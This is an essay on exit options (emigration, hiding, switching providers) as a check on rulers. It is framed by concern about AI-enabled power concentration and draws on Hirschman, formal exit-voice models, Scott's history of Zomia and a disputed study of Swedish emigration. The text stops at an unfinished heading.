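# Exit options as a check on AI-enabled concentrations of power

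## What is an exit option, and how can it restrain the powerful?

An exit option is a realistic way for a person to leave a state, organisation or service, whether or not she ever uses it. It gives her a little power over whoever governs her, employs her or sells to her, because they may lose her taxes, labour or business if she leaves. Political writers have counted exit among the checks on rulers since at least the eighteenth century, alongside courts and elections and sometimes as a substitute for them.

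Concern about AI-enabled concentration of power is a reason to look at exit options again. In such a concentration, a small group gains control over important decisions because AI does work that used to need many people's cooperation. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Somebody has to convince all those people that the work is good, or at least tolerable, which would not be necessary with an AI workforce. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a government, identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems) as the people most likely to do so. Its argument starts from the fact that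 even dictators now depend on other people, such as the soldiers who apply force and the civil servants who carry out orders.

This is a forecast, and Hadshar lists forces that push the other way, such as competition among AI companies, which might put equally capable systems in many hands. If the need for people's cooperation has restrained the powerful, then people's ability to withdraw it by leaving is part of that restraint.

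### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which describes two ways a discontented customer, member or citizen can respond. Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches brands or a citizen emigrates. Voice means trying to change things from within, by complaining, voting, striking or protesting. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people stay and argue when they could leave.

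Exit can weaken voice. The first parents to take their children out of a failing school tend to be the ones who care most about schooling, and they would also have complained the most had they stayed. Hirschman thought that public schools and the Nigerian railways had both suffered from this, because the departures removed the most effective complainers without hurting management enough to force an improvement.

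Hirschman dealt only briefly with the state in the book and returned to it in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). The essay revives Montesquieu's argument about the bill of exchange, a written order for payment that let merchants move money abroad without moving coin. These bills made traders' wealth invisible and portable, so a king who tried to seize it might find nothing. Montesquieu thought rulers therefore had to govern "with greater wisdom than they themselves might have intended". In 1778 the French economist Turgot hoped that the movement of people would have the same effect, forcing European governments to become just because America was now open to the oppressed of all nations.

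### When does a government give way?

Montesquieu assumed that the king needed the merchants. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) recasts Hirschman's framework as a game between one government and one citizen, in which the government's dependence on the citizen can vary.

The game starts after the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for example by imposing a new tax or withdrawing a right. The citizen can leave, in which case she gets the value of her life outside, E, and the government keeps the 1. She can accept the loss, which gives her 0, while the government keeps the 1 and also her continued support and investment, worth L. (The game calls this behaviour loyalty, whether or not she feels any attachment.) Or she can protest, which reduces her payoff by c. The government then either returns what it took, which leaves it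 with only L, or ignores her, and she has to choose again between leaving and accepting the loss.

The solution starts from the last move, where a citizen whom the government has ignored will leave only if E is greater than 0. If it is not, the government can ignore her without losing her, and since she knows this, she does not give up c to protest. If E is greater than 0, the government can either give way and keep L, or hold firm and keep the 1 but lose the citizen. It gives way only if L is greater than 1. So the government concedes only when the citizen could credibly leave and it would lose more from her departure than from the concession. Even then, if E is greater than 1 − c, she does better by leaving at once than by protesting. Clark and colleagues offer this as a reason why wealthy people under repressive governments often leave instead of fighting.

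In a longer version of the model, the government first decides whether to take anything at all. If it needs the citizen and the citizen can leave, it will not take the 1. An observer then sees neither protest nor emigration, which makes the power of exit hard to measure. A low emigration figure is equally consistent with a population that could easily leave but is content and with one that cannot leave.

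Most observers took the silence of East Germany's citizens as a sign that its government was secure, until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. East Germans then had a way out, those who stayed filled the streets in protest, and by November the ruling party had opened the Berlin Wall. On Clark and colleagues' reading, the party had always depended on its citizens but could ignore them because they could not leave. Hirschman had mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, but in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) he wrote that flight and protest had together brought down the East German regime.

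The game implies that protest achieves nothing unless the protesters could leave, which is too strong as it stands. This result depends partly on a very wide definition of exit, because Clark and colleagues count a vote against the incumbent as exit. If exit means only departure or withdrawal, the claim looks much weaker, since voters who would never emigrate often remove governments. The game also begins after the citizens have organised, and having no way out can help them do that. If a government multiplies the price of water, people can neither do without it nor easily move away, so they have a strong reason to join a protest. Hirschman similarly expected the rich to work hard at swaying public opinion in the largest countries, where their capital has nowhere better to go.

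So exit is one of several sources of power over rulers. But the objection doesn't undermine the game's narrower lesson that a threat to leave only influences someone who would be worse off if you left.

### Three ways of leaving

Physical exit means moving to, or hiding in, a place that an authority cannot easily find or reach. For example, a tenant who owes rent might move away without leaving a forwarding address. Jurisdictional exit means moving oneself, one's money or one's organisation under a different legal authority, as a family does when it moves to another state for lower taxes. Digital exit means leaving a monitored network, a platform or an AI provider for one that the same actor does not control, as friends do when they move their group chat to another company's messaging app.

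Exit options have different weak points. An emigrant with a passport can leave openly, but only if another state lets her in. A person can switch to a private messaging app without another state's permission, but the police still know where she lives.

The political scientist James C. Scott uses the term "legibility" for how easily a state can identify, count, locate and tax people and what they produce. Less legible people have a better chance of escaping the state's reach, as the hill peoples of Southeast Asia did in Scott's history.

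Some kinds of property are also more legible than others. Adam Smith, in a passage that Hirschman quotes, observed that land "can never be a secret" and cannot be moved, whereas the size of a man's capital is almost always secret and he can move it if officials pry too much. Governments that taxed the income from capital had to rely on a loose estimate. Clark and colleagues connect this with the rise of representative government in seventeenth-century England, where the crown could not easily count the wealth of wool producers and merchants and so had to bargain with them for revenue.

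### How much can a ruler take?

Suppose a ruler's subject produces 100. Life elsewhere would be worth 80 to her, but she would lose 10 by leaving, counting the journey, the things she abandons and the risk of arrest on the way, so leaving gets her 70. The ruler can take up to 30, because she then keeps at least 70 and has no reason to move. If he takes 31, she keeps only 69 and leaves.

Now the ruler builds a surveillance system that watches stations, border roads and bank transfers. Life elsewhere is still worth 80 to the subject, but her expected loss from leaving rises from 10 to 60. Leaving would now get her only 20, so the ruler can take 80. A one-in-two chance of capture is enough to add the extra 50, without any fee or fence, if capture would mean a loss of 100 in all. The ruler does not have to catch anyone. The subject stays at home in both cases, but she now keeps 20 instead of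 70.

The most the ruler can take is what she produces, minus what life elsewhere is worth to her, plus the cost of leaving. Each unit he adds to the cost of leaving lets him take one more unit, and at a cost of 80 he can take everything. Clark and colleagues apply the same logic in a tax version of their game. A citizen with income Y, taxed at rate τ, can credibly threaten to leave when the value of leaving, E, exceeds her after-tax income, (1 − τ)Y. If Y is 100, this caps the tax rate at 30 per cent when E is 70 and at 80 per cent when E is 20.

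The ruler can take at most 30, and may get less. The subject and the ruler are together 30 better off if she stays than if she leaves. If she has no say in how that gain is divided, the ruler can take all of it. Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats voice as a costly capacity to take part in setting policy, which earns an organisation's members a share of the gain from avoiding exit. An even split would leave the subject with 85. Her exit option sets the minimum she receives, and how much more she gets depends on her voice.

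Surveillance can also help the ruler without changing anyone's cost of leaving. Suppose three subjects each produce 100 and could each get 80 elsewhere, minus the cost of leaving. That cost is 10 for two of them and 60 for the third, but the ruler cannot tell which is which and has to charge everyone the same. If he takes 30 from each, all three stay and he collects 90. If he takes 80, two leave and he collects 80 from the one who stays. He therefore takes 30, and the other two subjects' exit options protect the third. Once he can see her bank balance and family ties, he can identify her, take 80 from her and 30 from each of the others, and collect 140. Clark and colleagues similarly find in their own game that people who cannot leave may still win concessions from a government that needs them, as long as it is unsure whether they can leave.

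### Four conditions

Exit can restrain the powerful only if people have somewhere to go. In the example, life elsewhere is worth 80, but that value can fall without the ruler doing anything. If other countries become poor, closed or equally harsh, so that life elsewhere is worth only 30, the ruler can take 80 even though leaving still costs only 10.

People also have to be able to reach the alternative. Hirschman admitted in a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, that he had considered exit "generally costless" except where loyalty is present. That assumption is reasonable for changing brands of soap, but not for leaving a country. The difficulty of leaving also varies greatly from person to person. Skilled workers can usually leave more easily than unskilled ones, and money is easier to move than either, so a government can be careful with those who could easily leave and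 brutal with the rest. Clark and colleagues cite Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments looked after the industries that relied on sophisticated technology and highly skilled people, and preyed on the general population.

The third condition is that the powerful lose something when people leave. In the example, the ruler loses the 30 he was collecting. A government that lives on oil can easily absorb such a loss, which is how Clark and colleagues explain why oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian rule. They argue that the share of revenue that comes from oil matters more than the amount. A ruler or company whose machines did most of the work might also lose little when people leave.

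Finally, exit restrains the powerful only if they cannot follow the people who leave. The game assumes they cannot, since a citizen who leaves receives E and the government has no further move. Real governments, however, pursue critics abroad, a practice called transnational repression, and threaten the relatives who stayed behind. If that takes 40 off the value of life elsewhere, leaving brings only 30 and the ruler's limit rises from 30 to 70. Companies can follow too, as when a platform buys the rival its users fled to. Montesquieu's merchants were safe from pursuit because their money could go anywhere "without leaving any trace".

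The third condition can backfire, because a ruler who loses when people leave has as much reason to stop them from leaving as to govern better. Ireland and East Germany both lost people at an alarming rate in the 1950s. Ireland adopted a plan to develop its economy, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall.

### Restraint and escape

Leaving can greatly help the person who goes without helping anyone who stays. Two peoples of central Brazil in Hirschman's 1978 essay illustrate the difference. Among the Nambikuara, as the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss reported in 1944, families who found a chief too demanding left to join a band with a better one, so a chief who wanted to keep his followers had a reason to moderate his demands. Among the Kayapó, whoever lost a formal duel had to leave the village. The winner had no such reason for moderation, and Hirschman supposes that "good riddance"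 was the usual reaction to departures after a quarrel.

Most people who leave are not trying to discipline anyone. Hirschman wrote in 1970 that the Europeans who settled America had no thought of improving the communities they left, and that any effect on those communities was unintended. Leaving can still affect a ruler, who loses taxpayers whatever their motives. But he may be relieved when the people leaving are the discontented, and authoritarian governments have often exiled their opponents for this reason. An open border can make a ruler treat his engineers more carefully and also rid him of dissidents.

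The threat to leave works for whoever can make it, against good policies as well as bad ones, so the restraint it imposes is not always welcome. Hirschman noticed that capital flight, which Montesquieu had praised as a curb on arbitrary kings, was by the 1970s often a response to governments that wanted to tax the rich or spread the gains of growth more evenly.

People can escape a ruler if they have somewhere to go, a way to get there, and no pursuer who can follow. Their ability to leave restrains the ruler only if the ruler minds losing them. A refuge, meaning a place or network in which people can live or communicate beyond an authority's effective control, may therefore be very valuable to those inside it without influencing how the authority treats everyone else. For example, a ruler who needed nobody could let anyone leave without treating those who stayed any better.

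## How did people live beyond the reach of states, and what ended it?

Rulers in premodern Southeast Asia needed to keep their people, because land was plentiful and farmers were scarce. In 1600 the region had about 5.5 inhabitants per square kilometre, compared with roughly 35 in India and China. A family that found a king's demands too heavy could leave and clear a new field in the forest. Scott (2009) argues in *The Art of Not Being Governed* that so many families did this, over some two thousand years, that runaways and their descendants came to dominate the population of the hills.

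Scott calls these hills Zomia, a name the historian Willem van Schendel proposed in 2002, from local words for "remote" and "people". Zomia is the land above about 300 metres from the Central Highlands of Vietnam to northeastern India, including parts of Burma, Thailand, Laos, Cambodia and four Chinese provinces. It covers about 2.5 million square kilometres, a quarter the area of Europe, and about 100 million people from minority groups live there.

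### Why people left the valleys

The valley kingdoms lived on irrigated rice, which feeds many people from a small area, so a king could keep his farmers, soldiers and food within a few days' march of the court. The farmers paid tax in grain, served in his army and owed him unpaid labour (corvée). Crowding people and animals together and relying on one crop also made epidemics and famines more likely. Kings went to war mainly to seize captives, whom they resettled near the capital. Scott thinks slaves, captives and their descendants probably made up most of the population of the early states.

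Rulers tried hard to keep people in place. The Thai and Burmese states tattooed their taxpayers, as Delalande notes in *Zomia, Land Without State* (2013), a review of Scott's book. Burmese royal edicts of 1598 and 1643 ordered soldiers to keep living near the court and off-duty palace guards to farm their fields. Scott takes such orders as evidence that people kept leaving. In the early nineteenth century, the Burmese king Bò-daw-hpaya demanded so much tax and labour for his wars and pagodas that families fled in large numbers, and his officials recorded tracts of abandoned farmland.

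The largest push came from the Chinese state's expansion southward. The peoples in its path either became Chinese over time or moved away, often after a failed revolt. Good records of this begin with the Ming dynasty in 1368. Uprisings in southwestern China in the mid-nineteenth century drove millions more to look for refuge. People also moved from the hills into rich and peaceful kingdoms, and their grandchildren might leave again.

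### Friction of terrain

A king who wanted his runaways back had to send soldiers after them and feed those soldiers on the way. Rough ground makes this harder and so limits how far a state's power extends, an effect Scott calls the "friction of terrain".

Distance limited a state's control even on flat ground. A team of oxen pulling a cart of grain eats the equivalent of its whole load in 250 kilometres. If the oxen must also be fed on the way home, a journey of 125 kilometres each way delivers nothing, unless they can graze along the route. Scott estimates that a kingdom with level land and good roads had little control over anyone more than about 300 kilometres from its capital. Understanding Society's *Zomia*, a blog essay on the book, points out that on that scale a kingdom of Chicago would barely have controlled Milwaukee.

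Hills further reduced the area a state could reach. A traveller on foot covers about 24 kilometres a day on flat, dry ground. In January 1892, during the dry season, a British lieutenant named Ainslie averaged about 13 kilometres a day crossing the hills of eastern Burma with a hundred military policemen and a train of mules. At that speed, a 300-kilometre march takes 23 days instead of 12 or 13, and the column needs food for the extra days. Ainslie noted that nobody could use the route in the rains.

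Hills shrink the area a ruler can control by more than they shrink the distance his men can travel. If they halve the distance his men can cover in a day in every direction, they cut the area within a day's march to a quarter. Scott tested this on a map of Mung Yang, a small town in Burma near the Chinese border, using a formula that estimates walking speed from the slope of the ground. A statelet based there would have controlled less than a third of the area it could have controlled on a plain.

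Water transport extended a state's reach. By one estimate, moving goods by sea in thirteenth-century Europe cost 5 per cent of what it cost by land. Most of Southeast Asia's larger kingdoms stood near the sea or a navigable river. A kingdom could control a town several hundred kilometres downstream more firmly than a village in the hills near the palace. The Burmese kings at Mandalay and Ava, for example, ruled towns far down the Irrawaddy but not the nearer Shan Hills to the east.

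This friction hindered the state more than the people leaving it. A family on foot could go almost anywhere, including places the king's grain carts could not reach. The first section's fourth condition for exit, that the powerful cannot follow those who leave, therefore held in the hills for centuries without anyone having to defeat an army.

### Farming that is hard to tax

Rough ground protected people only if they could feed themselves on it. Scott uses the term "escape agriculture" for ways of farming that also made the harvest hard to take. Irrigated rice, by contrast, is close to ideal for a tax collector. It grows above ground in permanent fields and ripens all at once, so he can estimate the yield in advance and arrive with soldiers at harvest time. It also keeps well and is worth the cost of carting.

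Most hill people instead practised shifting cultivation, clearing a patch of forest, planting it for a while and then moving to another. One household might grow sixty or more kinds of plant, ripening at different times in scattered plots, and also hunt and gather in the forest. To tax them, an official would have had to find the plots and then visit them repeatedly.

Root crops were even harder to seize. A farmer can leave cassava in the ground for up to two years and dig it up a meal at a time, so she has no granary for soldiers to empty, and a fire burns only the leaves. As late as the 1980s, farmers in Burma secretly planted sweet potatoes despite the military government's ban, because its agents could hardly confiscate them.

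Cassava, maize and sweet potatoes, which arrived from the Americas from the sixteenth century onward, made leaving the state more attractive. The Hmong, who fled Chinese armies into the mountains of Laos and Thailand, sold opium, and the opium poppy grows well only above about 900 metres. Hill rice generally fails above 1,000 metres, so a community that depended on both crops would have been confined to the narrow band between. Maize allowed the Hmong to settle some 300 metres higher, where officials were less likely to come. Because the new crops raised the value of life elsewhere, a ruler could take less from his subjects before they were better off leaving.

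### Small groups and changeable names

Hill people often lived in hamlets of a few families, and many of these hamlets had no chief with real authority. This frustrated the British when they took over Burma, because they preferred to govern through local rulers. Their chief commissioner from 1887 to 1890 complained that the Chin, a people of the western hills, had only village headmen, so nobody could negotiate for the Chin as a whole. Among the Kachin in the north, some villages had killed or deposed their hereditary chiefs. The Lisu of northern Thailand satisfied officials by naming a headman, but chose someone nobody in the village had to obey.

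An outside ruler had no easy way to gain control because there was no leader to bribe, threaten or hold responsible. But the habits that made exit easier also seriously weakened voice, because people who could scatter easily found it hard to act together. When they did rebel on a larger scale, they usually needed a prophet whose authority reached beyond any one family or village.

Identities in the hills were flexible too. Colonial officials found people who spoke three or four languages, and families whose ethnic identity had changed within a generation. A person who could pass as a member of several groups had a choice of allies and was hard to register. Groups with an oral culture had no written genealogy, so they could also revise the story of their origins when their alliances changed.

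Scott even suggests that some peoples may have given up writing deliberately. The Akha have a legend that they ate their buffalo-hide books when starving on their flight from the valleys. He concedes that the evidence for a deliberate choice is "almost entirely circumstantial", and the anthropologist Joel Robbins, reviewing the book for Bookforum, judged that this part of the argument involved a good deal of conjecture. Scott also offers a simpler explanation, that a group of runaways could have lost writing without anyone deciding to abandon it. Probably fewer than one person in a hundred could read even in the valley kingdoms, and those few had the best prospects there and the least reason to leave.

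### Maroons and Cossacks

Maroons were people who escaped from slavery, mostly in the Americas, and founded their own settlements. Palmares in Brazil had perhaps 20,000 inhabitants, and the maroons of Suriname were at least as numerous. They settled in swamps, forests and mountains, often where there was only one approach, which they could watch and block with thorns and traps. Like the hill farmers of Asia, they grew root crops in scattered plots, but they lived much closer to the people hunting them and depended on goods they secretly bought or stole from nearby plantations.

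Some maroons became so costly to fight that colonial governments made peace with them. In 1739 the British in Jamaica signed a treaty with the maroons of the island's western mountains that recognised their freedom and land. In return, the maroons agreed to hand back later runaways and help the British put down revolts. The Dutch made similar agreements in Suriname in the 1760s. These treaties let the maroons live securely without hiding, but people still enslaved on the plantations lost a refuge because the maroons now had to send them back.

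The Cossacks began as runaways from all over European Russia, many of them fleeing serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's estate. In the sixteenth century they settled on the grasslands around the Don River, where they learned from their Tatar neighbours to live on horseback. Land was plentiful, every family could use it, and local assemblies made decisions. Open grassland gave them little cover, so they relied on remoteness, speed and their ability to fight.

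That ability made the Cossacks both dangerous and useful to the tsars. The three great peasant uprisings that threatened the Russian empire all began in Cossack lands. After one revolt failed in 1708, the tsar let the Cossacks keep their autonomy only if they supplied him with equipped cavalry. After another, in 1773–74, a Cossack nobility with titles and estates replaced the assemblies. These nobles owned serfs, even though runaway serfs had founded Cossack society.

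Both cases fit the argument that rulers make concessions to people they need or cannot easily defeat. But in both, the rulers bargained with people who had already escaped, on terms that helped the rulers control everyone else.

### Were the hill people really refugees?

Scott's book persuaded many readers that earlier writers were wrong to treat hill peoples as leftovers from a more primitive age. His case for his own view is less secure. A review in the historians' journal Connections praised him for undermining the old view but concluded that he "does not really establish his case" for the new one.

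Written evidence that people fled from states is thin for most of the two thousand years. Scott calls the record "somewhat speculative until 1500". He also accepts that some peoples, such as the Wa on the border of Burma and China, had lived in the hills long before refugees arrived. His clearest parallel is northern Luzon in the Philippines. The anthropologist Felix Keesing concluded that almost nobody lived in its mountains until lowlanders fled there from Spanish rule. If so, nearly all the later inhabitants must have descended from refugees. Scott has no case this simple for Zomia as a whole.

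Exit can check a ruler only if his subjects are able to leave. A people who had always lived in the hills would show that life without a state was possible, but not that a king's subjects could reach it. The abandoned farms in Burma are better evidence that they could, because the king's own farmers left.

Motives are even harder to establish. According to Williamson's *Agency, Identity, and Place* (2017), Scott infers people's attitudes to the state from the choices they made. Delalande objects that Scott explains nearly every custom politically, from growing sweet potatoes to family structure, and neglects causes such as climate. By Scott's own account, shifting cultivation usually produces more food per hour of work than irrigated rice, though less per field. People with plenty of land therefore had a good reason to prefer it even if no state was near.

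The more convincing cases are those in which people changed their way of life under threat. The Siriono of Bolivia grew crops in villages until about 1920, when influenza and smallpox killed many of them. Stronger neighbours were attacking them and they risked enslavement, so the survivors gave up farming and began moving about in small bands. An anthropologist who later lived among them mistook them for a remnant of the Stone Age. During the Second World War the Jakun of Malaya fled upriver from the Japanese army and lived largely on cassava, sweet potatoes and bananas. They ate their roosters so the crowing would not give them away.

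These examples show that people sometimes take up such practices to escape, but not that every hill farmer did so for that reason. The motive made no difference to the tax collector, since cassava planted to save work is just as hard to seize.

Critics have also questioned how free and separate the hills were. Delalande cites the historian Victor Lieberman, who points out that hill communities had plenty of conflict and violence and were less equal than Scott often suggests. Hill people raided the valleys and also captured slaves to sell to the valley kingdoms. Some built small states. In the 1820s, Karenni leaders in eastern Burma set up a kingdom modelled on those of their Shan neighbours, which gave them control of the local teak trade. Nobody living in the hills seems to have used the name Zomia, so hill people probably did not think of themselves as sharing one long resistance to the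 state.

Scott describes much of this himself. He replies that hill people were avoiding being subjects, who owed taxes and labour, and often wanted the trade and alliances a kingdom could offer. That answers the point about trade well enough, but it is a weaker answer about the captives hill people sold or the villagers under an ambitious chief, because escaping a king did not protect people from their neighbours.

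Delalande also objects that in Scott's account, valley rulers pursue much the same goals in much the same way for two thousand years, while only the hill people adapt. Delalande asks whether states might also have learned from their failures and found looser, more indirect ways to govern. The treaties with the maroons and the tsar's use of Cossack cavalry suggest that some did.

### How the refuge closed

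Scott writes in his preface that his argument makes little sense for the years after the Second World War, and in his first chapter he ends the period it covers at "say, 1950". By then or in the following decades, governments had what he calls "distance-demolishing technologies", such as railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters.

Each of these removed a particular obstacle. Trains, unlike pack animals, did not eat the food they carried, so an army could draw its food from much further away. All-weather roads let soldiers and officials travel during the rains, which had once closed the hills for months. Aircraft could cross a mountain range in an hour, where a column of mules took a week. A telegraph or telephone line let a small border post call for help.

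Governments also had new reasons to make the effort. The old kingdoms had mostly wanted captives and forest goods from the hills, and they could buy the goods. Modern states claimed full authority up to their borders, and they wanted the timber, minerals, oil and hydroelectric dam sites within them. They put armed posts on the borders, registered people no official had ever listed, and made shifting cultivators settle in permanent villages. In the 1950s and 1960s, Vietnam ran a "Campaign to Sedentarize the Nomads" and a "Storm the Hills Campaign".

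They also moved large numbers of people from the crowded lowlands into the hills, a policy Scott calls engulfment. The settlers grew crops for sale, and governments expected them to be loyal. In time they could outnumber the original inhabitants, who then lived among the state's supporters without having moved. Elsewhere governments removed the difficult terrain. Saddam Hussein's government drained the marshes of the lower Euphrates, which had sheltered people from state control for two thousand years.

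States overcame difficult terrain gradually. When Chinese troops occupied Tibet in 1951, their advance force in Lhasa came close to starving within six months. China sent 3,000 tons of rice by sea to Calcutta and then over the mountains by mule, and brought more food from Inner Mongolia with 26,000 camels, more than half of which died or were injured. Terrain still made it extremely hard to supply troops, but a modern state was willing and able to do it. In Burma, communist and Karen rebels held out until 1975 in the Pegu Yoma, a range of modest but rugged hills in the middle of the country's rice plain.

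### Ignorance and distance

Some of the protections described above would have survived even if a premodern king had owned a perfect map of every person and every field. Ainslie could name the towns on his route in 1892 and still needed nine days to travel it. The British knew where the Jamaican maroons lived when they signed the treaty, and the tsars knew where to find the Cossacks. Mountains, swamps, the rainy season and malaria, which killed soldiers sent into the jungle, made people hard to reach whether or not anyone knew where they were.

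Other protections, such as hidden plots, underground crops and changeable names, would have failed at once, because they helped only while officials did not know what people had or who they were. Moving house depended on distance as well as ignorance, because it left the ruler's information out of date only if his men travelled too slowly to catch up. Having no chief helped even when outsiders knew about it. The British knew that the Chin had no common ruler, but still had no one to negotiate with.

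Karen villagers in modern Burma, whom Scott also describes, relied on distance and concealment. The army had moved many villagers to sites beside its bases, where it could take their labour, money and food. Those who fled usually went uphill or upstream, to places near their old fields but far from any road, where rough ground slowed pursuit. If soldiers followed, they moved further up. Villages of fifteen to twenty-five households broke into groups of seven or fewer, and then into single families if soldiers came near, because soldiers were less likely to catch small, less visible groups. They planted tiny, scattered plots and lived partly on wild roots and leaves. To stay unnoticed, they gave up most of their schooling, trade and religious festivals. Cameras, biometrics and drones threaten that concealment even in places that no road reaches.

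## Has the ability to leave made rulers govern better?

Rulers who were losing people have treated those who stayed better in some places and much worse in others. A farmer who fled to the hills of Burma escaped the king's demands, but her flight did not necessarily help her neighbours. The king might have lowered their taxes so that they would stay, but he might also have tattooed them to make them easier to catch, or made them cover her share.

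### Councils and hidden harvests

The political scientist David Stasavage argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) that rulers in many early societies shared power because they were too weak to rule without consent. *Rediscovering Democracy* (Visnjic 2020), a review of the book, draws from it three conditions that made shared rule more likely: the society was small, the ruler did not know what his subjects were producing, and he needed them more than they needed him. The third condition held if, for example, the ruler needed soldiers and his people could move to new territory.

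Stasavage uses "early democracy" loosely, for any society whose ruler needed the agreement of a council or assembly, even if only the elite sat on it. By that standard, it was common. A Cato Institute review of his book reports that, of 186 societies in a standard anthropological sample, more than half had local councils and about a third had central ones.

In the book, the effect of exit is clearest in colonial America. Governors there had few officials and too few workers, and settlers who disliked their rule could move to open land. Even governors sent by merchant companies, such as the Virginia Company, had to consult the colonists, and the colonies developed assemblies that a large share of men could vote for. Stasavage adds that the promise of political rights attracted immigrants.

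Ahmed and Stasavage tested part of the theory on the same anthropological sample in *Origins of Early Democracy* (2020). They argue that if every field in a district yields about the same, a tax official who has seen one harvest knows roughly what all the farmers can pay. If yields differ from field to field, he has to rely on what the farmers tell him, and they have a reason to understate their harvests. Giving farmers a say in government is one way to get their cooperation, so councils should be more common where land quality varies over short distances, and they were. Rulers could also build a bureaucracy to measure the harvest, and Ahmed and Stasavage found signs that bureaucracies took the place of councils.

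This mainly tests the claim about information, because soil quality doesn't show whether the people farming the land could leave. The effects of information and exit may also be hard to separate, since land that varies a lot from field to field may well be hilly, and hills are good places to flee to. The correlation would look much the same whether exit mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

Visnjic accepts that each of Stasavage's conditions helped, but finds it unclear how many of them a society needed. Many democratic Greek cities levied no direct taxes, so their leaders are unlikely to have shared power to find out what farmers could pay. There is clearer evidence that rulers with an established bureaucracy could govern without consent. When the early caliphs conquered Iraq, they took over a working administration and could soon rule without assemblies. Emperors in Han China did not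 need consent either. They had one official for every 440 people, a ratio that Stasavage, quoted in the Cato Institute review, calls astonishing for a premodern society.

### Sweden's emigrants and the people who stayed

About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. That was a quarter of the country's average population over the period. Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, tried to measure how this affected politics in the places the emigrants left.

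Comparing places with many and few emigrants could easily mislead. A harsh landlord might drive people abroad and also crush the local union, so that emigration appeared to weaken unions even if it helped them. A prosperous town might produce both emigrants and trade unionists. Karadja and Prawitz therefore needed what economists call an instrument, something that affected local politics only by making people emigrate.

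The researchers used weather and geography to explain why some places lost more people than others. Unusual frosts in the growing season ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867 and set off the first great wave of Swedish emigration. More than 95 per cent of emigrants sailed from Gothenburg or Malmö, so a family with a failed crop was more likely to leave if it lived near one of these ports. Early emigrants then sent letters and prepaid tickets home, and up to half of all emigrants travelled on such tickets, so a few bad years could affect how many people left a place for the next half-century.

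Frost and living near a port might each change local politics by themselves. Frost, for instance, might make people demand more poor relief. But if frost affected politics only through hunger, the difference between municipalities hit by frost and those spared should be about the same near the port of Gothenburg as far inland. Karadja and Prawitz attribute any extra difference near the port to emigration.

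Karadja and Prawitz (2018, working paper) estimate that doubling a municipality's emigration over thirty years raised membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party by 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality to the 90th percentile. Ten per cent more emigration raised participation in the 1909 general strike by 0.32 points. In the national elections from 1911 to 1921, the same increase raised turnout, which averaged 60 per cent, by about 0.8 points and the left's vote share by 1.2 points.

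These results are about voice, and they run against Hirschman's early worry that the most vocal people would leave and the rest would fall silent. Welfare spending is better evidence of how people were governed. In 1918 local voting was still restricted by wealth, and a rich person's vote could count up to forty times as much as a poorer person's. Even then, municipalities with more emigration spent more per head on welfare, which included support for the unemployed, the disabled, widows and the old. In 1919, when votes became equal, doubling emigration raised this spending by about 1.1 kronor per head, or 40 per cent of the average. Small municipalities with more emigrants were also more likely to replace open town meetings with elected councils, which local elites could less easily dominate.

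The 1918 result looks like a concession, because the people who controlled the budget were mostly not those who received the money. Karadja and Prawitz think a better outside option probably helped workers bargain, but they cannot rule out other explanations. Emigration also seems to have raised wages and drawn more of the remaining workers into industry, where unions recruited. That cannot fully explain the effects on membership and strikes, which remain even when measured per industrial worker. The departure of non-members cannot fully explain the rise in membership rates either, because the effect holds even under the extreme assumption that none of the emigrants would ever have joined.

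There is also more direct evidence that emigration made it safer to organise. Swedish employers routinely fired, evicted and blacklisted union members. In the town of Ljusne, one employer owned all the buildings and banned political organising. In a clash in 1906, leading Social Democrats lost their jobs and others faced eviction. More than a hundred workers then emigrated, many of whom had contacts in America because people from the town had emigrated in earlier waves. National newspapers covered the departure, which badly damaged the reputation of the owner, a count who sat in parliament. When the plant closed the following year, the company announced pensions for its older workers.

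Landowners also worried about losing their workers, but they wanted to give away as little as possible. In a 1904 parliamentary debate about helping poor farmers buy land, the agriculture minister discussed whether the plots should be large enough to live off, or small enough that their owners would still have to work for somebody else. In 1913, a public commission on emigration published a 21-volume report that recommended political reforms to persuade people to stay, instead of restrictions on leaving.

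### The dispute over the Swedish result

In a comment on the study, the economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2020) argued that the measured effect is not real. He wrote that about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants were missing from the data, in a pattern that distorts the estimates, and that the study had not properly accounted for other ways in which frost, or differences between the areas around each weather station, could have affected politics. He reported that the relationship disappeared when he corrected any one of these problems.

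In *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom*, Karadja and Prawitz (2020) replied that his argument about missing emigrants contradicted the results of his own test, and that two further tests showed no such distortion. They also objected to his comparing only municipalities that shared a weather station. This restriction removes most of the differences in frost that the study relies on, so the estimates could easily become too imprecise to detect a real effect. Their results held up when they allowed for more complicated effects of frost and changed how they grouped regions.

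Pettersson-Lidbom did not accept this. A January version of his comment, *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), added that the study ignored migration within Sweden. According to Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), the version published in a replication journal that year found that the results depended on the study's choice of control variables, its measure of emigration and its method of calculating statistical uncertainty.

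The objection about uncertainty is probably the hardest to dismiss. The study covers about 2,400 municipalities but has only 32 weather stations for the crucial years, so many neighbouring municipalities share a single frost reading and are not fully independent evidence. The estimated effects also last suspiciously long. Municipalities with more historical emigration still voted further to the left between 1998 and 2014. That might be a legacy of emigration, but the same pattern would appear if the combination of frost and nearby ports happened to pick out places that had always been different. In the study's favour, the instrument was unrelated to soil quality, mortality or population growth before the emigration began, and frosts outside the growing season had no similar effect.

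The Swedish figures are the best available estimate of what exit did for those who stayed, but they could still be wrong. The evidence from the workers of Ljusne and from the minister's worries about plot sizes does not depend on the weather data, but it doesn't show how large the effect was across the country.

### Why scarce workers became serfs

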